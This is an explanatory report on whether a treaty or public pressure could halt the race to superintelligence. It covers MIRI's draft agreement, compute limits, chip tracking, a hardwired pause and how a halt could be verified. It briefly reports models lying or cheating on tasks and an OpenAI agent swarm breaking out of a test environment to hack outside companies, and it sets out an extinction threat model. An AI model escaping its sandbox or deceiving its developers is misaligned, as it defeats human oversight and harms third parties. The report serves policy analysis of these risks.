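# Can a treaty stop the race to superintelligence, or can public pressure and protest make the companies stop?

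## What is in dispute, and who would have to stop?

Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, but several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers, politicians and campaigners fear that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Most people who fear this want the race to stop, or at least slow down, but they disagree about how. Some want a treaty led by the United States and China, some want national laws, and some want to pressure the companies directly. Some governments and commentators oppose all of them, either because they think a slowdown is the greater danger or because they do not believe in the threat.

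### What the companies are building

Frontier companies, which people in the field often call labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model picks up its general abilities from a large amount of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Many proposals to stop AI would restrict training but not inference, so people could keep using today's chatbots.

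Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (four trillion trillion). Computation on that scale needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments might be able to detect and limit it.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. A partial version already exists. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a November letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body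 that tests models, wrote that the full version "has come a lot closer in recent months".

### Why some expect extinction and others do not

The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction starts from how engineers make AI models. An automated process, rather than hand-written code, shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, and nobody can then read a goal off those weights or edit one in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit, build on this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They note that models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, while developers still fail at problems far easier than controlling a superintelligence: users can trick models into ignoring their safety rules, and models sometimes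 lie or cheat on the tasks they are given. If AI takes over AI research, they argue, it might go far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Humanity would get only one try at controlling a system at that level. If the system's goals did not specifically include human survival, it might kill people deliberately, to prevent them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

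Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked outside companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a more capable swarm that was equally out of line with its makers' intentions could have caused catastrophic damage.

Nobody knows how to measure the likelihood of the worst outcome, so the figures in circulation are personal judgements. Scher and colleagues report that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and that Amodei has said 10 to 25% for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, its now chief executive Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish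 at the top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at everything, while the majority gave a lower chance.

The doubters dispute different claims. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He adds that not building AI would also harm people, including those whose diseases it might have cured. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in 2025, arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over decades and that people can control by ordinary means. President Donald Trump has dismissed the fears as being about things that will not happen, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants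 calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

### Halt, pause and pacing

Three different demands go under the name of "stopping AI", and people who make one of them often get credit or blame for another.

A halt is an enforced, open-ended stop to work that makes the most capable AI more capable. MIRI's draft agreement proposes one, and Scher and colleagues expect that it might have to last for decades. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a shorter demand. Its open letter asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A ban on superintelligence alone doesn't specify which training run would go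 too far, and nobody knows that in advance. MIRI therefore wants to stop well short of superintelligence, before AI can automate AI research.

A pause is temporary by design and can involve one company or all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that humanity would be better off with an option to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). The headline wrongly presents support for that option as a call for a slowdown.

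Pacing means slowing development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe AI is possible. This is in tension with his company's statement in June that it wanted the option of a pause, although a company can want that option without wanting to use it now.

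Supporters and critics of pacing disagree about whether it reduces the danger or only delays it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver ought to stop. He had first read Amodei as offering to slow to 50, but after the November essay he revised the figure to 85. He was reacting to Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for research on its successors during the first 14 days after training it. If there are six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, the waits add up to twelve weeks. Amodei would answer that the 14 days are an experiment, and that he wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. The underlying disagreement is about what the extra time is for. Amodei believes that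 a year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk, while MIRI's researchers believe that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence or can say how many years it will take to find out.

### Why nobody stops alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, have about equally good models, and the heads of both believe that continuing to race carries a real chance of disaster and that stopping together would lower it. If A stops alone, the world is hardly safer, because B keeps training and its next model is as dangerous as A's would have been. A also loses customers, investors and staff to B, and with them its influence over how the technology develops. If B stops alone, A gains these instead. Each company therefore has a reason to continue whatever it expects the other to do, and both keep racing although both would prefer that both had stopped. This is a collective-action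 problem, often called the prisoner's dilemma when there are two players.

People inside the companies describe their position in much the same way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Companies have an interest in saying this because it explains why they have not stopped.

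One way out is a conditional commitment, a promise to stop if and only if named rivals also stop. It works only with verification, a way for each party to check that the others have stopped.

Countries face the same problem on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that everyone capable of a large training run, in every country, would eventually have to stop.

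Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the players believe, and much of the dispute over treaties is about how dangerous the technology is. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill the winner along with the losers doesn't want to win and would gladly stop once sure that the others had, so the only difficulty is trust. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous would see a joint stop as a loss for everyone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a position close to this second one in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters".

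### Four routes, and who takes them

A treaty has to change the decisions of governments, above all those of the US and China. MIRI has advocated one in the most detail, but its researchers concede that the political will does not yet exist. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of AI and proposes an international standards body instead.

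A national law needs only one country's legislators. ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, lobbies legislators for such laws. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its head, Miotti (2026), urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei also pursues national law, but with a milder aim.

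Public demands, such as open letters, boycotts, staff petitions and lawful demonstrations, put pressure on company executives, who need a good reputation and willing employees, and on politicians, who need votes. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, both work largely in this way. PauseAI uses legal protests to push for an international treaty to pause frontier development. The 1,386 employees appeal directly to the US government, bypassing their employers. They ask it to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they don't ask for a slowdown now, as many headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he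 thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis.

Confrontation means blockades, hunger strikes and other acts that disrupt a company's work or put the protester at risk. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent ban, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. Its activists want to change the decisions of the people who work there and get the public's attention.

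The company heads who favour pacing belong to none of these groups, and some of their critics want them to go faster. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news item, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would hand a kill switch to officials whom nobody has "aligned". He also objects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Trump also objects, telling reporters that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way. Amodei's September essay had warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead, and China's Foreign Ministry complained that such talk disrupts global AI governance. Beijing called the Americans' appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. This rebuffed the companies but did not rule out negotiations.

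### Early December 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Hours after Amodei's request, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be loosened as safety techniques improve. In the same essay, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". By Freedom Bunker's count, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

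No binding treaty limits any of this. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G20 accord during his country's presidency in 2027. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that this would still need the support of the United States and China. On 4 December, King Charles III presented a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Burnham plans to outline his own ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later in the month. Anthropic's next pre-training run is due to begin in January, unless Amodei is dissatisfied with progress on security and alignment by then.

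## What would a treaty have to forbid?

Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so a treaty has to forbid things that inspectors can find earlier, such as very large training runs and unregistered chips. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who now heads ControlAI, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty built around a worldwide cap on computation. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed attempt, and its fifteen articles combine a similar cap with controls on chips and research.

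For legal purposes, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No developer could safely test a model for that ability, so under their draft treaty, anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A company with an oversized model could not defend itself by saying it only wanted a better chatbot.

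### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council can act only when both agree. It sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, watch training runs and review research day to day. Either government can veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's head can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

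Other countries could join, and only members could own or make AI chips in dangerous quantities. The council could invite some of them to its debates but would not have to give them a vote. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the United States and China hold the power anyway, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt quickly. It would still be a lot to ask of the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print advanced chips, or of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips. Both would have to open their most valuable factories to inspectors under rules written by the United States and China.

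### The limit on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs permission. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. It could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could examine the model during training and pause the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

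A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training that makes a pre-trained model more capable or better behaved. For models that existed before the agreement, Scher and colleagues count all later training as post-training. OpenAI could therefore keep serving GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, but could train it only a little more.

It helps to turn these limits into machines and days. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which can do at most 990 trillion operations a second (9.9 × 10^14) in the number format the draft uses. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable round figure. A group of 1,000 such chips then does 5 × 10^17 operations a second. Dividing 10^24 by that gives 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The other limits follow in the same way:

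| Size of run | Rule in MIRI's draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Permission and monitoring begin | 2 weeks | 6 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | Upper limit for post-training | 5 months | 2 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Upper limit for all training | 4 years | 23 days |

The 16-chip column covers the largest group of chips the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. Someone with 16 chips would need four years to break the ban on large runs, and by then the result would probably be out of date. They could pass the lower threshold in two weeks without anyone noticing. The chip rule therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the permission system for smaller runs.

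Frontier models are far above the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the limit to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, roughly estimates that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. At the rate used above, that comes to between 5 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 to 800 times the limit. The true figure may be higher, since newer chips are faster than the H100. A data centre of that size would reach the 10^24 limit in less than six hours.

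The ban would thus cover much more than the next generation of models, making it illegal even to repeat the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because they think one set too high could be fatal, which is worse than the expense of one set too low. They also expect models of a given size to keep improving until the agreement takes effect. They call their numbers best guesses and say negotiators should study and revise them.

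Scher and colleagues had another reason for wanting AI development to stop early. Once a developer has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that can largely automate AI research, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to police what people do with the finished model, which is far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues designed the draft in 2025 to avoid this. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. If governments adopted the draft now, the same reasoning might require them to restrict some models that people already use.

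### Gathering the chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft would require each member state to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster. Individuals would almost never own that many. The draft counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, are linked by very fast connections, or work together on the same task, so that owners can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper.

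The sites would have to be few enough and open enough for the technical body to monitor them all. A site would have to close if inspectors could not confirm that its chips were doing only permitted work. The same would apply to chip factories, and anyone who sold or moved advanced chips would need the technical body's approval.

Scher and colleagues would require owners to register existing chips as well as new ones, although it would be easier to register only new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. They argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, so a large hidden stock stays dangerous even if it becomes a small share of the world's total. They also expect that if registration were voluntary, each government would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

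### Why the draft restricts research

Many people who could accept a limit on training will object to a limit on what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they include it because engineers improve AI both by using more computation and by finding methods that get more out of the same computation. They cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for long enough, a dangerous model would fit on home computers, which governments may be unable to monitor and which Scher and colleagues think they should not monitor.

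Gradual progress would at least give some warning, but a sudden jump might not. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. Someone could also find a very different approach that needs few special chips, which would make limits on chips useless. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a limit set below the size of today's models would not by itself pause AI development, because data and methods would keep improving.

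The draft would restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover research into training a model across many distant sites, and into more powerful or efficient AI chips and how to make them. The technical body would decide whether to review a project or ban it outright. Scher and colleagues believe the rules could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. MIRI cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear research secret from the moment anyone did it.

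The line between forbidden and permitted work would be hard to draw. The draft expressly allows work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, industrial automation and self-driving cars. But researchers who build such systems often borrow methods from general-purpose AI, and a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a chatbot. Whoever ran the research division would have to judge many such cases, with both American and Chinese officials involved.

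### What stays legal and what it costs

Most people who use AI at work would notice little at first, because companies could keep running existing models. The technical body could also authorise some training runs, such as for safety research or medicine. But users would miss out on further improvements, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan, along with losses for industry and financial markets. They also concede that the United States would give up its lead and that inspectors might leak secrets. To limit leaks, inspectors would read sensitive data at the developer's own site, under supervision and with a record of what they saw. These measures offer modest protection, since some of the inspectors would work for the rival government.

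The paper also admits that a government could abuse the monitoring system. The government would know where all the large groups of chips were, what many of them were doing and which researchers had dangerous skills. The paper argues that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, it suggests narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and openness about how officials use those powers. The comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt that it is coming would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

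MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and track the chips and research in their own countries. Next they would set up secure lines between senior officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs. The two countries have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which resembles part of this second stage. After that they would negotiate limits, test inspection methods together, sign the agreement and persuade others to join. The early steps require little of either country and would be useful even if no treaty followed, but they would not stop any training run.

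### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. MIRI would let people keep general-purpose AI chips but would monitor what they do with them. The researchers would instead have manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. Until then, owners would have to register the old chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was training on them.

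Such chips are possible because training changes a model's weights over and over, while inference leaves them as they are. A manufacturer can restrict the operations that only training needs, or even build the weights of one approved model into the chip itself. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. As *Hardwired* reports, the company claims that its chip, the HC1, runs that model eight or nine times as fast as the previous leader, though nobody had published an independent test. Engineers linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025). Both designs were meant to save energy, which suggests that companies might want the chips for their own reasons. But Llama 3.1 8B is tiny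 compared with a model like Astra, so the HC1 does not prove that anyone could do the same with a frontier model.

Few companies would currently buy a chip that can run only one model, because a better model appears within months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three of the working paper's authors, argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a Spanish version of their essay, that a pause would remove this drawback. But if researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, nobody could replace the weights in chips already sold, although the HC1 allows small adjustments.

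The plan depends on a handful of governments being able to cut off the supply of chips that can train AI. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, which use extreme ultraviolet lithography. Each machine ships on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. China has gone furthest towards making everything at home, but Fithian says it is still not close and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, adds that only three firms make the fast memory that frontier chips need, and also concludes that halting production is feasible. The HC1 needs neither that memory nor advanced packaging, so governments might be able to cut off both without stopping production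 of inference-only chips.

The chips already in use are a bigger difficulty. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that tracking new production is much easier than tracing chips after their sale. Fithian answers that businesses leave long paper trails, since a company that buys $10 million worth of computers will want to deduct it from its taxes. This is a good reason to expect honesty from companies, but it has little bearing on a government that wants to hide its own chips. The English version of the essay, in Mint, concedes that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census.

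They assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can check on the other. They think a pause could then last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They are reassured that going well beyond Astra in secret would today take, by their estimate, hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. But if the computation needed for training kept falling to a third of the previous year's level, after ten years it would be about one 59,000th of what it was at the start. In theory, two chips could then do what took 100,000 in 2026. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because nobody could try out new methods in large runs. Even so, a ten-year pause depends on research into efficiency slowing a lot, and they do not ask for a ban on that research in their essay. Scher and colleagues ask for one because they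 don't want to rely on such a slowdown.

The two plans also differ on inference. Under the hardwired pause, people would run approved models on fast new chips, and more of them each year. MIRI's draft would put research into more efficient AI chips under review or ban it, so governments could not adopt both plans without rewriting that rule. Inference could also be dangerous if the approved models are good at AI research. Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, points out that a model on inference-only chips could not train its successor. But it could still help people invent better training methods, which they could use in a hidden data centre or save for the end of the pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research, but warns that the scanning would have to cover nearly every AI chip because inference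 takes relatively few.

Both plans would allow some new training. MIRI's technical body could authorise special runs. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. They also warn that companies with approved models could become protected monopolists unless governments regulated them.

### How a halt would end

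A common objection to MIRI's draft is that it has no plan for ending its limits on AI. Some people who would welcome a short pause fear that an open-ended one would become a permanent ban, and that humanity would then never get the medicine and wealth that advanced AI might bring. Finke reports that some see the lack of agreement on how to end such limits as an obstacle to a treaty.

Scher and colleagues tie the end of the restrictions to evidence instead of a date. Governments might lift them once alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also require strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI with care. The draft provides for a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of, say, five years might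 greatly reduce the danger, but they doubt that anyone can know beforehand that it will be enough. Leaders who had prepared for a long halt could shorten it later, but if they had set the end date too early, they might not get a second chance.

This is a fair answer to the claim that there is no exit from the halt, but it does not settle who would decide that the conditions had been met. The council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely, whatever the scientists concluded. Researchers would also have trouble building a record of success, because the only new models they could test their methods on would come from special runs that the technical body allowed.

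A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year, however, the other members could take steps to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. In practice, it could not resume the race after leaving. MIRI considers this essential because it believes a single developer anywhere could endanger everyone. It would also be hard for a government that came to see the treaty as a mistake to free itself from the restrictions.

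Finke looked at how eight sets of earlier agreements can end, including treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them lists conditions under which the whole treaty lapses, and most cover only what happens when one member wants to leave. MIRI's draft is therefore less unusual than its critics suggest. But Finke also assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring much faster economic growth, and they had no comparable reason to want to end the ban on biological weapons.

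Finke considers a fixed expiry date, which many treaties have and everyone can verify. But companies confident of the date could spend the last years preparing for a burst of development. A council of experts could instead decide when the treaty ends, though governments might reject its verdict, for example because they worried more about unemployment than about extinction. Finke recommends a mixture, in which the members would agree on a fixed period and at its start set up an organisation to lay down the conditions for safe development when the period ended. He would let a state withdraw in an emergency at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He keeps the notice short because he worries that a country outside the treaty might catch up while the members were still waiting to leave. MIRI proposes a longer notice period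 to protect the remaining members against the one that leaves.

In their essay, Eichengreen and colleagues say how long a hardwired pause could last, but they name no test that AI would have to pass before the pause ended. When it ended, the world would have far fewer training-capable chips than it has now, which would slow a new race. The delay might be short, though, because the factories would still be running and could presumably go back to making training-capable chips.

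Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his AI Futures Project prefer a pause with a planned restart. In their scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. MIRI would consider 2035 far too late to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) raises a different problem with such a pause. If the stock of computing power keeps growing, a country that starts cheating in the fourth year can overtake the most advanced models from before the pause in less time than one that starts in the first, even if its models begin just as far behind. The same would apply to MIRI's draft wherever monitored factories kept producing general-purpose AI chips. Halting production of chips that can be used for training removes most of this growth, but it also makes the pause harder to accept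 for countries and companies that have just spent heavily on chip factories.

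## Could a treaty be verified and enforced?

Governments that agreed to a halt would each want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and check what they are all used for. Under MIRI's draft, they would also have to make sure that nobody was doing forbidden research. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as AI comes to need fewer chips, because inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about.

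### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors could search for AI chips or for the data centres that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on the chips, because a secret data centre may be hard to spot and a training run could be split across several small ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has used sales records to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest, but training Astra took perhaps a tenth that many. Smuggling makes chips harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

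The draft gives each government 120 days to gather its chips and hand over a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. After that, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would start with the largest sites, which are the easiest to find and could break the training limit fastest. Scher and colleagues want every site with more than 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, monitored from the first day, sites above 1,000 by day 10, and sites above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest groups of chips, which seems inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in their treaty text.

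Size matters most when searching for data centres from the air. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, but could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have a cooling tower, so one that does stands out on a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

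These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though it says the largest of these would be difficult to hide. But Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000. They would look for unusual electricity use and send inspectors into aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted them. They would also interview builders, cooling technicians and suppliers.

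Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved the request, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But either the United States or China could block approval of an inspection on its own territory. Refusing an inspection would look very suspicious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, and negotiators would be wise to add that rule to the draft.

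### Following new chips

New chips are much easier to track, because so few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from manufacture through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation at a declared site. They could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large, fast memory and specialised circuits. The council could also cap yearly production to stop countries from stockpiling chips to use after leaving the treaty.

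According to *How to Catch a GPU*, such a system would probably work today, and a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. But the paper does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China is building its own chip supply chain, so the system would need foreign inspectors in Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

Inspectors would have less to do if each chip could report its location. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far the chip was from each server. It would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a hidden chip appear to be somewhere else. Today's chips are not secure enough to prevent this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips whose controls could withstand a competent state were two to five years away. In November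 2025 they knew of no significant progress and still expected such chips to take two to five years.

### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors are monitoring the chips, they need to know what the chips are computing, preferably without learning the owner's secrets. In one method, similar to a financial audit, the operator declares every job, and inspectors check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time. They also rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. They would have to rerun them in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

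The audit would have to be very accurate. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 10,000 H100s do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors accounted for 99% of those, the remaining 1% would be 1.3 × 10^23 operations, more than the draft's limit on post-training. Over eight months, the unaccounted operations would add up to the limit for all training.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates to its weights, whereas inference mostly involves sending text in and out. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to everything else, so it could serve users without joining a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code.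 But 128 H100s working alone could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so inspectors would need other checks too. The method would also become less useful if researchers found ways to train over slow connections, which is partly why MIRI's draft restricts that research.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American think tank RAND, describe six ways of checking that could back each other up. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The others use security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between them, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The methods that exist today mostly rely on people or on access to the building:

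| Check | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, installing cameras | Usable now | Foreign inspectors must enter the site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Conspirators may be loyal or good at lying |
| Slow outside connections | Minor changes to existing equipment | Better methods of training across distant sites |
| Copying traffic or measuring power | Years of research and testing | A determined state could probably fool early versions |
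| Security features inside chips | Unsolved technical problems | Owners may have to replace old chips |

Until better tools exist, MIRI's draft would require switching off any chips that inspectors cannot vouch for. Unproven technology is therefore less of an obstacle to a halt than it first appears, at least for chips that inspectors have found, and mainly limits how many of those chips people can keep using. Governments and companies would probably resist a treaty that left most of their chips idle, so better tools could still make a treaty easier for them to accept.

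Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification, but their working paper has not been peer reviewed and deals with thousands of chips running for months. It offers little reassurance about the groups of 17 or 100 chips that MIRI also wants to monitor. Verification would also be weaker at military data centres, because the draft treaty would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. A government might well choose such a site for a secret project.

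### Checking a ban on research

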